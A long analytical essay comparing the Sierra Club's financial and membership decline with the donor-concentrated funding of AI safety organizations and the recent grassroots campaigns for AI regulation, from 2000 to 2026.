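Revenue rose 22 percent in 2017, the first year of the first Trump administration. It was 8 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, but consumer prices rose about 23 percent over the same period, so the money bought roughly an eighth less.

Between 2018 and 2020, the Sierra Club's staff pay rose 46 percent while its revenue rose 6 percent. The club had hired and given raises as though the surge in donations would continue. It made these decisions before Ben Jealous, a former president of the civil rights organization NAACP, became executive director in early 2023.

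The $40 million deficit was a forecast. The New Republic reported in 2023 that the club expected it in the coming year, and that the board had approved budget cuts that would reduce it to $2.3 million. The tax returns show a surplus of $1.2 million for 2023 and a deficit of $2.8 million for 2024. These results can look healthier than the club's day-to-day finances, because accounting rules require it to record a gift for several years' work in the year it arrives. The club's leaders told staff in July 2025 that it had run budget deficits in both years.

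Blackford made this accounting rule part of her defense. She said a capital campaign brought in record donations in 2019 that then paid for several years of work, which made the later years look worse than they were. But the tax returns show contributions of $143 million in 2019 and more than that in every year from 2021 to 2024. She may have been including gifts to the separate Sierra Club Foundation, which passes money on to the club. She also said the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. The tax returns support this, showing an increase of about $26 million, or 20 percent, but prices rose by more than that over the same period.

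The Progressive Workers Union, which represents about half of the club's staff, blamed management. In *Nation's oldest environmental nonprofit plans third consecutive year of layoffs* (2025), the union counted 97 union jobs lost between January 2023 and April 2025 and expected the total to reach about 140. It asked why the club was laying people off while spending more than $20 million on consultants, executive salaries and other executive expenses.

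Executive pay, at $4.2 million in 2024, makes up only a small part of that sum. Eliminating it would have covered about a tenth of the projected $40 million gap. Consultants cost more, at $5 million in the first half of 2025 alone. The union's complaint about priorities was fair, but with staff pay above $80 million a year, the club could hardly have avoided cutting jobs without new income.

### Did a wider mission drive members away?

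Fahrenthold and Brown argued that the club lost its focus, and then its strength, by taking up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. They cited Jim Dougherty, a director who had objected to the 2019 budget, which he said assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to equity work and two to defending the Arctic refuge. An internal language guide warned employees about words such as "vibrant" and "hardworking."

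Blackford replied that the club never had 108 people working only on equity. The Times itself had said that most of the 108 were existing staff whose duties had changed, not new hires. Karpf, who rejoined the board in 2024, said the reporters had confused internal workplace initiatives with the club's public campaigns, and that the club had kept campaigning on climate throughout. He also noted that directors have made this complaint before. In the 1960s a director, Alexander Hildebrand, dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book had alerted the country to pesticides, as "some woman who is not a scientist."

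Legal Planet argues that advocacy groups hire young staff who are to the left of the founders and donors. In its account, people who share a cause then compete to show commitment, and the group's position becomes more extreme than most of its members wanted. This is a plausible account of how a group might become more extreme, but it offers no evidence about why members left.

Either the equity budget or Biden's election could have started the decline. The budget dates from 2019, the year the number of champions peaked, and the election, which made many environmentalists less worried, came a year later. The union says the club eliminated its equity team and environmental justice campaigns under Jealous, yet membership fell another 11 percent in 2024. If members had left mainly over the equity work, the losses might have slowed once the club cut it back, although people who had quit may not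 have noticed the change. A survey of lapsed members could show how much the wider mission mattered, but neither side has cited one.

### The missing surge

Before 2025, environmental groups usually gained members when Republicans held the White House. The Sierra Club grew in reaction to James Watt in the 1980s and to Trump in 2017. Trump's second term brought no such gain, at least at first. The number of champions fell in the month after the 2024 election, and Blackford told the Times there was no direct "Trump bump."

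Karpf compares this with Reagan's second term. People who had taken environmental protection for granted are less shocked by a second defeat than by the first. In 2025 the administration was also threatening many other things the club's supporters cared about. Karpf writes that someone who worries about both the climate and masked agents seizing neighbors will concentrate on the neighbors.

The club's leaders gave the Times a similar list of outside causes, blaming inflation, the stock market's fall in 2022, and reduced alarm after Biden's election. *From today's NYT': "the downfall of the Sierra Club" !!!* (2025), a thread Wolff began among Pennsylvania volunteers, summarizes their list. Another volunteer in the thread passed on the union's point that nonprofits were competing harder for donors.

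McDonnell reports that many environmental organizations had financial problems in the year to February 2026, which supports these explanations. He mentions shrinking small donations, federal cuts, and large donors such as Bill Gates turning to other priorities. But outside conditions can't explain why the Sierra Club let its payroll grow so much faster than its income. The end of the surge was probably the main cause of the shortfall, and the club's own hiring had made it very vulnerable.

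### Staff, managers and volunteers

The club's internal conflict began before Jealous arrived. Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave* reports that his predecessor resigned in 2021, after consultants found that the club had tolerated "anger and aggression" from managers and leaders. Around then the club set up a new process for handling complaints. Some volunteers told the Times that the club had investigated them without saying why. Their objection seems to have been justified, since Karpf conceded that the introduction of the process "was not great," and Blackford said the club had since worked to make sure people knew of the allegations against them.

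A staff-run group can tell its volunteers what to do or work without them. In the Sierra Club, volunteers share authority with several hundred employees who have their own unions and managers. Karpf thinks this arrangement produces a lot of power when it works but takes constant effort to maintain. He estimates that more than half of the loss of trust came from the aftermath of the pandemic, though he helps govern the organization and so has an interest in defending it.

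Under Jealous, the main conflict was between the executive and nearly everyone else. In June 2024 the union announced that more than 90 percent of the 330 staff who voted had supported a motion of no confidence in him. In April 2025 Robert Bullard, a leading scholar of environmental justice, asked the board to hold its own no-confidence vote. He said Jealous had broken promises to a Black community in Alabama whose homes kept flooding because a highway had been widened.

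On June 7 the board approved a $144 million budget by 10 votes to 5. The treasurer, Cheyenne Skye Branscum, voted against it and said she had been excluded from preparing it. In a June 30 letter to the board, 117 managers wrote that Jealous had "profoundly failed" as a leader. Several state chapters then passed or endorsed no-confidence resolutions.

The board put Jealous on leave in July and dismissed him in August. McDonnell says it dismissed him over allegations of sexual harassment and mismanagement. Two former directors had defended Jealous, who is Black, saying he was the target of racist misinformation and character assassination. He had also inherited the payroll that made the first layoffs hard to avoid.

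According to Stanford's report on a lecture he gave there in March 2025, Jealous said that fewer members were now known as "the neighbors who get your neighbors into the outdoors." He and Karpf both thought the club had suffered from people spending too little time together, though they agreed on little else about its direction.

### How the staff-led groups fared

Chapters and elections probably did not cause the Sierra Club's money troubles, because NRDC had such troubles too. NRDC is a similar group, but it has no chapters and its members do not elect its board. In the year to June 2024 it spent $219.9 million and took in $204.3 million, according to ProPublica. Its deficit of $15.6 million was more than five times the Sierra Club's for 2024.

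NRDC could afford it more easily. It had net assets of about $478 million, enough for more than two years of spending, while the Sierra Club's $111 million would have lasted about eight months. (Both figures include money donors have reserved for particular purposes.) Large gifts help build such reserves. In November 2020 Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund awarded $100 million each to NRDC and EDF, each award worth more than five years of the Sierra Club's dues.

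Earthjustice, which began as the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, did better still. Its *Financial Statements* for fiscal 2025 show revenue of $207.2 million and spending of $183.7 million. But $30 million of the revenue came from investments, and without that income the group would have run a deficit too. Individuals gave 77 percent of its donations and foundations 17 percent, so a group without chapters does not have to depend on foundation grants.

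These comparisons cover only a year or two for each group and can't isolate the effect of governance. They suggest that reserves mattered more than chapters to how comfortably a group got through the mid-2020s. A large endowment also lets a group ignore critical members or donors for longer.

### What chapters and elections protected

The Sierra Club's structure did not keep its members from leaving. While membership fell, the number of local groups rose from about 361 in the club's 2020 filing to about 446 in its 2023 filing. The club has repeated the 2023 figure in each later filing, so it may not have checked how many of those groups are still active. The Izaak Walton League had also lost most of its members while its chapters and conventions remained intact.

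The club still has chapters and elections, but they have not freed it from patrons, and its income now looks much like that of a professional advocacy group. Annual dues brought in $17.4 million in 2024, or 9.5 percent of revenue in the audited accounts, compared with 28.6 percent in 2002. The club spent more than that, $23.9 million, on its membership program. Donors restricted the use of about two-thirds of the contributions it received. Michael Bloomberg was the main backer of its campaign against coal plants, and in 2025 the club wound down some national campaigns because the grants for them had run out.

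The elected board offered some protection against bad leadership, though it acted slowly. All members get a ballot each year, and a vote is valid if 5 percent of them take part, which at the end of 2024 meant about 30,600 people. Karpf says he would not have run for the board in 2024 if he had thought all was well, and his election is an example of what Hirschman called voice. But members had also elected the board that approved the 2019 budget, with only Dougherty objecting. The board put Jealous on leave 13 months after the union's vote, and only once managers and chapters had joined in. The first organized opposition came from employees, who could have formed a union even if the Club had no members.

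The chapters have a more definite value in court, where the club still brings cases. In February 2026 it and other groups sued the EPA for abandoning its legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. Blackford told McDonnell that having chapters across the country lets the club establish standing in practically any courtroom, which the Supreme Court's 1972 decision made important. But EDF and NRDC can show standing through members who belong to no chapter.

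Chapters also kept some people active through the turmoil, although the national organization cut its allocations to them by a quarter in 2024 and laid off ten chapter employees the next year. In its filing for the first half of 2025, the club estimated that it had 10,895 volunteers, not far below the roughly 12,700 members who were active in local groups in 2003. Chapters and groups ran about 4,769 outings with 21,000 participants in 2025. Even if all the participants were members and nobody went twice, they would have made up less than 4 percent of the membership.

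## How AI safety organizations came to rely on a few donors, 2000 to 2026

Most AI safety organizations have never had members or collected dues, whereas the Sierra Club collected $17.4 million in dues even in 2024, a bad year. They grew out of research institutes and effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers by estimated impact, and a handful of rich people funded them. EDF and NRDC also began with experts and patrons, but they soon recruited members, which few AI safety organizations tried to do.

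### Institutes and their donors

In 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both institutes wrote mainly for researchers. The Izaak Walton League's members in Sioux Falls could campaign for a sewage plant, but the danger these institutes described lay in the future and in no particular place, so a local chapter would have had little to do.

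The first big donors had made their money in technology. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research the next year. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, grew into Open Philanthropy. That organization has made AI grants since 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

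Effective altruism supplied many of the recruits and much of the reasoning. Someone who estimates the impact of every dollar will probably prefer one good researcher to a thousand petition signatures, at least while few politicians have heard of the problem. The movement's local and university groups introduce people to the field, but they don't elect the boards of AI safety organizations.

### Who pays in 2026

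Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund is a platform for such grants and includes itself in the list. The table summarizes the bulletin's figures as of November 1.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
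| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave 72 percent of the 2025 total, and the top three funders gave 89 percent. For 2026 the expected shares are 54 and 78 percent. A common measure of concentration is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares. It gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is 1.8 for 2025 and an expected 3.0 for 2026.

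The apparent improvement depends on other funders carrying out their plans. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. If all the other funders gave half the amounts projected in the table, Coefficient's share would be 70 percent, about the same as in 2025.

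Some money appears twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants itself. FAR.AI, a research group outside the table, also funds researchers from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Double counting makes little difference to the shares, since removing both BlueDot and Manifund from the 2026 list would raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

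Counting donors rather than funds makes the field look slightly more concentrated. Until 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main alternatives to Coefficient, distributed only Tallinn's money. In its main 2026 round, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. With these gifts included, about 56 percent of the 2026 total depends mainly on him and Tuna. However, each fund uses its own evaluators, so a project that Coefficient rejects can still get Moskovitz's money through another fund.

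The totals combine money promised with money paid. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, lists examples including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most government money. Coefficient therefore provides a smaller share of all AI safety spending than of AI safety philanthropy, but most of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy.

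Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and training grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI teams and posts as lukeprog, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that Good Ventures would supply about $1 billion for AI grants that year. He expected a newly hired grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in their first year.

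Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, sooner than a federation could have decided.

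### Fortunes tied to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, held equity worth roughly $130 billion according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). An AI safety budget of $250 million is about 0.2 percent of that, so the Foundation could afford that budget even if OpenAI lost 90 percent of its value. The Foundation's board is a bigger uncertainty than OpenAI's value. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the Foundation shares all but one board member with the company and does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

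Several other funders bought into Anthropic early. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who now funds Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also invested. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Early investors who kept their shares would have made an enormous gain.

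Some funders have tried to limit the conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so they gain nothing if policy work they fund helps one of those companies. This removes a motive for bias, but it doesn't make the fortunes behind the grants more stable.

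AI safety organizations have already lost one large donor suddenly. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a philanthropic fund that planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, with AI among its priorities. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Money already paid out wasn't entirely safe either. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later went to court for details of the $6.5 million in payments FTX had made to the Center for AI Safety.

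Having several donors protects a group only if they don't all lose money at the same time. Suppose five donors each supply a fifth of a group's budget, and each has a one-in-ten chance of halving their gift next year. The chance that all five cut at once is one in 100,000 if their fortunes are independent, but one in ten if they all hold the same AI shares. The real donors are somewhere between these two cases, since much of Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook.

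One advantage of tying safety money to AI shares is that the shares will probably be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when safety work is most urgent. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. The hedge fails if share prices fall while the technology keeps improving, for example because cheap competitors take the profits. A donor who holds AI shares may also lose money when a grantee succeeds in restricting AI companies.

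### Who has a voice

The critics' first charge against mailing-list groups was that members have no voice. Sierra Club members who only send money can still vote, but a typical AI safety organization has no members, so its staff and board decide everything.

Donors have more influence when they advise an organization that has no members to offer other views. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, from a spring 2026 attempt to map the field, mention a longtime funder of safety groups who appeared in senior positions at four organizations. Frequent donors often end up in leadership or advisory roles at the groups they fund. The notes don't suggest that anything improper happened.

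Everyone else can complain in public, which is what Hirschman called voice. When Muehlhauser wrote that a shortage of grantmakers was holding up the field's money, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five good organizations able to absorb another $10 million. His comment got more votes than the post. Muehlhauser answered the next day with several reasons why good groups still have funding gaps, including Coefficient's lack of time to reinvestigate every grantee every few months. In June a rejected applicant posted the letter in which Coefficient said more than 1,500 people had applied for the jobs. Commenters could get an explanation this way, but they had no vote on what Coefficient did next.

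In 2026 the organizers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund experimented with inviting a panel of nine organizations, including the Center for AI Safety, to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The organizers later corrected messages that had described the panel as able to veto grants. Even a veto would have given a say to other professional groups and not to the public.

### Which work goes without money

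The second charge was that groups set their agenda by what raises money. AI safety organizations appeal to a few dozen grantmakers, who will read long technical proposals that would fail in any test mailing. This probably widens the range of work that can get funded, but it leaves large gaps.

According to Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, perhaps most activities that would help AI safety have no significant project working on them. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and software to secure AI development. Muehlhauser adds a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. Coefficient attributes the gap mainly to a lack of promising applications. That may be true, but it is a funder's explanation, and people who expect a funder to dislike their idea often don't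 apply.

Coefficient increasingly fills these gaps by choosing a project and then looking for someone to run it. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to a new organization called Resolution, where the researcher Geoffrey Irving leads work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). When the Ford Foundation helped create NRDC, by contrast, the lawyers and students involved already had plans. If a funder writes the plan before recruiting the founder, its preferences shape the agenda directly. Coefficient may be choosing the right projects, but if it isn't, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake.

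Small or awkward projects struggled to get funding for a few years. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, many of them to individuals, but only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. BlueDot has since filled some of the gap, with 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November. Demand for small grants still exceeds supply. In a $1 million round run by a new project, grantmaking.ai, 581 people and groups applied, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money.

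Funders also turn down work because of its tone. The organizers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund say they do not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse." Some applications its evaluators recommended never went through. In October the fund withdrew one grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A grantee who hears about such a case may well become more careful, which is how taming would work. But Tallinn also wants to fund speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so the fund does not avoid ideas that would hurt AI companies.

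### One funder's judgment

The third criticism was dependence on patrons, a danger that grantees recognize. Muehlhauser says that good organizations still have funding gaps partly because they are trying to diversify their funding, and that money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.

Coefficient's influence extends beyond its own grants. Muehlhauser says it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), which sought $3.9 million to expand the research organization, told potential donors that both Coefficient and Longview had evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to people in their networks. A group that fails such an evaluation could lose several donors at once, and adding donors who follow the same advice would not make it much less dependent.

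### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI demanded to know who was funding some of its critics while it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit to a more conventional company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas in the case. OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to Musk.

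One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI wanted his private communications about a California AI bill, SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had in effect asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have told it that Musk did not.

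OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of any lawsuit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards. Calvin wrote, in an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, that a subpoena limited to Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk might have seemed to be in good faith, but he objected to the demand for everything else. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October OpenAI had not responded.

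Encode and the Midas Project both kept criticizing OpenAI after the subpoenas. The episode still shows a drawback of relying on a few large gifts, because an opponent can suggest that a rich rival is behind the group. An organization with 100,000 small donors could dismiss that suggestion more easily, though it would still be open to such demands. In the 1950s, Alabama tried to make the NAACP hand over its membership lists, but the Supreme Court stopped it.

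The OpenAI Foundation may soon be the second-largest funder in the field. Any group that takes its money will have a funder whose directors nearly all sit on the board of OpenAI, the company that sent the subpoenas.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's public offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI systems that improve themselves "yet races to build it first," and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, alongside the statement, the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

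Many signers had nothing to do with AI safety funding, including Nobel laureates and the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Bill McKibben of 350.org signed too. The signatures of people whose organizations depend on grants are more telling. Irving signed as co-founder of Resolution, a few months after Coefficient announced its $160 million. The center received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. If these donors expected their grantees to protect Anthropic, that did not stop Irving from signing.

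This is good evidence that grantees feel free to attack a company close to their funders. But the signers did not criticize Coefficient or Tallinn, so this is not a case of a group openly opposing its largest patron. Resolution also had its grant already, so a better test will be whether the signers' next applications succeed. No leader of Redwood Research or Epoch AI, which also received large Coefficient grants, is among the prominent names on the statement's website, but those leaders may have disagreed with the statement. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair and president both signed, could risk annoying other donors more easily than most groups because it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021.

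On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company said it did so to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 12 days after the statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that the critics caused it.

### Two state laws

Small professional groups can help pass laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, after OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. The law makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and share assessments of catastrophic risk. Calvin had kept quiet about his subpoena during the negotiations because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and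 OpenAI. A group that relied on members responding to its mailings would have been tempted to publicize the subpoena at once.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

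These victories are evidence that a group can win without a mass membership, but the conditions were favorable. Democrats controlled both legislatures, and a simple majority could pass a bill, whereas the climate campaigners of 2009 had needed 60 senators. The groups had also lowered their demands after Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill in 2024. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Nobody knows whether the same groups could get a law passed if every large AI company opposed it.

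The groups also had a success in Washington in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that Senator Ted Cruz had promoted. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* credit Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group with 34 employees, an estimated budget above $20 million and funding from Coefficient and others. The group can claim only part of the credit, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties also fought the moratorium.

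Congress could still override the state laws. In October 2026, a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. The climate credits of 2022 lost much of their value within three years, and SB 53 has no large group that visibly benefits from it and would defend it.

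### Grants instead of mail

AI safety organizations avoid the worst problems of direct mail. BlueDot's rapid grants provide up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and the average decision takes five days. To collect $20,000 in dues, the imaginary mail group that charged $25 a year would have had to send 80,000 letters, which would have cost $32,000. A grant-funded group also has no mailing list that shrinks by 40 percent a year, so it doesn't need alarming news to recruit replacements.

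A group funded by grants can also hold complicated positions. While accusing OpenAI of intimidation, Calvin said that he got value from its products and that its safety research deserved "genuine praise." If a fundraising letter had included those remarks, fewer people would probably have responded. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's draft bill as stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and a grant-funded group can lobby on that basis without having to turn it into a slogan. But it still needs a few grantmakers to find its position reasonable.

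But these groups have no dues to fall back on. If Coefficient cut its giving from $1 billion to $500 million, the other funders in the table would have to increase theirs by nearly 60 percent to make up the difference. Replacing the money with dues would take about 29 organizations that each collected as much as the Sierra Club does.

A cut of that size would still leave Coefficient giving more than it did in 2025, when the field was hardly short of money. But by then its grantees may have hired more people than the smaller sum can support. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 in another year. The Sierra Club hired in the same way during the first Trump administration, and it had to lay people off even though dues were still coming in.

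## Attempts to build a public membership for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

While most AI safety organizations were writing for grantmakers, a few organizers began looking for ordinary supporters. PauseAI started in 2023, and several more campaigns followed in 2026, when many voters were becoming alarmed about AI. All are free to join, and none advertises an election in which supporters choose the national leaders, as Sierra Club members do.

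### What joining involves

PauseAI comes closest to an association with chapters. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. Volunteers form national and local groups, which hand out leaflets, hold protests and lobby politicians. PauseAI says that by 2026 it had built a presence in more than 15 countries with less than $600,000 over three years, and that its biggest protest, in London, drew 300 people. It is a Dutch foundation, a legal form that has no members, so volunteers can run a local group but can't vote out the leaders. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own staff.

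Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 when she was in high school, also has local groups, mostly made up of students, but a few paid staff did its lobbying for California's SB 53. Having chapters also did not make it independent of institutional funders. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide from October 2025, reports that Encode had received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

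Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. Organizers call this structure a snowflake, and it fits what Hahrie Han calls organizing. The group has a charitable arm for education and training and a second arm for dealing with candidates, much as Friends of the Earth split in two to get around limits on lobbying.

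ControlAI mobilizes its supporters by asking them to write to their legislators. It is a nonprofit company in Britain and a lobbying nonprofit in the United States, and its staff have drafted bills for both countries. By about the start of 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and more than 100 British parliamentarians supported its call for binding regulation, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The site found no major funders that ControlAI had disclosed.

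The Center for AI Safety's pledge takes even less effort. On Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a visitor gives a name, an email address and a postal code to endorse "a global slowdown through international agreements." The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the fall of 2026. Video creators promote the pledge to their audiences, which they say total more than 300 million subscribers. That total counts a person once for each channel they follow, and subscribers have not necessarily signed the pledge.

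Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. People join by adding their names and can then attend or host events. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for bringing in millions of people in 2026, agreeing on a federal agenda with other organizations in 2027, pressing candidates in 2028, and having binding regulations in force by January 1, 2030.

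Firebell was only a proposal in November 2026. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, described it in *Memo* (Grace, 2026) as a giant human fire alarm. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" by talking to their families, writing to politicians or ringing actual bells. They would vote on guides to these activities, but the memo's outline doesn't include a vote on the statement or the leaders. Such a group keeps growing only if each member recruits more than one other person on average. If 100 founders and all later members recruit an average of 0.8 people each, Firebell will stop growing at 500 members.

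| Campaign | What a supporter does | Who decides | Known funding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Volunteers in a national or local group | The foundation's leaders; volunteers run local groups | Under $600,000 over three years | More than 15 countries |
| Encode | Joins a student group | Staff and board | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Three full-time employees (2025) |
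| Humans in Control | Joins or leads a volunteer team | Staff; volunteers lead teams | Small and large donations | Teams forming in several states |
| ControlAI | Writes to legislators | Staff | – | Over 100 British parliamentarians in support |
| Team Human | Signs a statement | Center for AI Safety | – | Creators with over 300 million subscribers |
| Irreplaceable | Adds a name, attends or hosts events | National organizers | – | Events in 50 cities and campuses |
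| Firebell | Endorses a statement, recruits others | Members vote on activity guides | – | Proposal only |

### The walkout of October 20, 2026

Irreplaceable's first big event was a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. Like 350.org's days of action, it had a central date and demand, and local people hosted the events. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, about two dozen protesters held signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech."

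Attendance at one office on a Tuesday is a poor guide to national turnout. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, and a walkout at Fordham University. If 50 sites each drew 25 to 50 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 2,500, probably not much more than the turnout at the Keystone XL sit-in of 2011.

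But Irreplaceable was only about two months old, and it could draw on other organizations. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, the Women's March and the union National Nurses United. These groups already had supporters and organizers. Health Care for America Now used its partners' supporters and organizers to build a field campaign without founding chapters. The small crowds suggest that most of Irreplaceable's partners lent their names but turned out few of their own people, although some may have joined too late to do more.

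### Money for local groups

Vael Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), a late-November roundup of grassroots groups, calls such work very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates thinks little time is left to slow AI down, and that extra money would help most if it came within weeks. Gates adds that a group that is always short of money gets used to thinking small. Most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody checked them independently. Gates also founded one of the groups.

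These groups do seem to get little money, even with those reservations. PauseAI's $600,000 over three years is about $200,000 a year, while the 13 funders in Manifund's list gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025. In 2026 PauseAI warned that it could pay its bills only until October. Showing that the groups get too little is harder, because grantmakers may have overlooked a good opportunity, or they may have considered it and doubted it would work.

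Donors who wanted to turn public worry about AI into political power mostly paid for election campaigning. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) that favored regulating AI spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms. Pro-industry PACs spent $27.9 million. Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the largest network favoring regulation.

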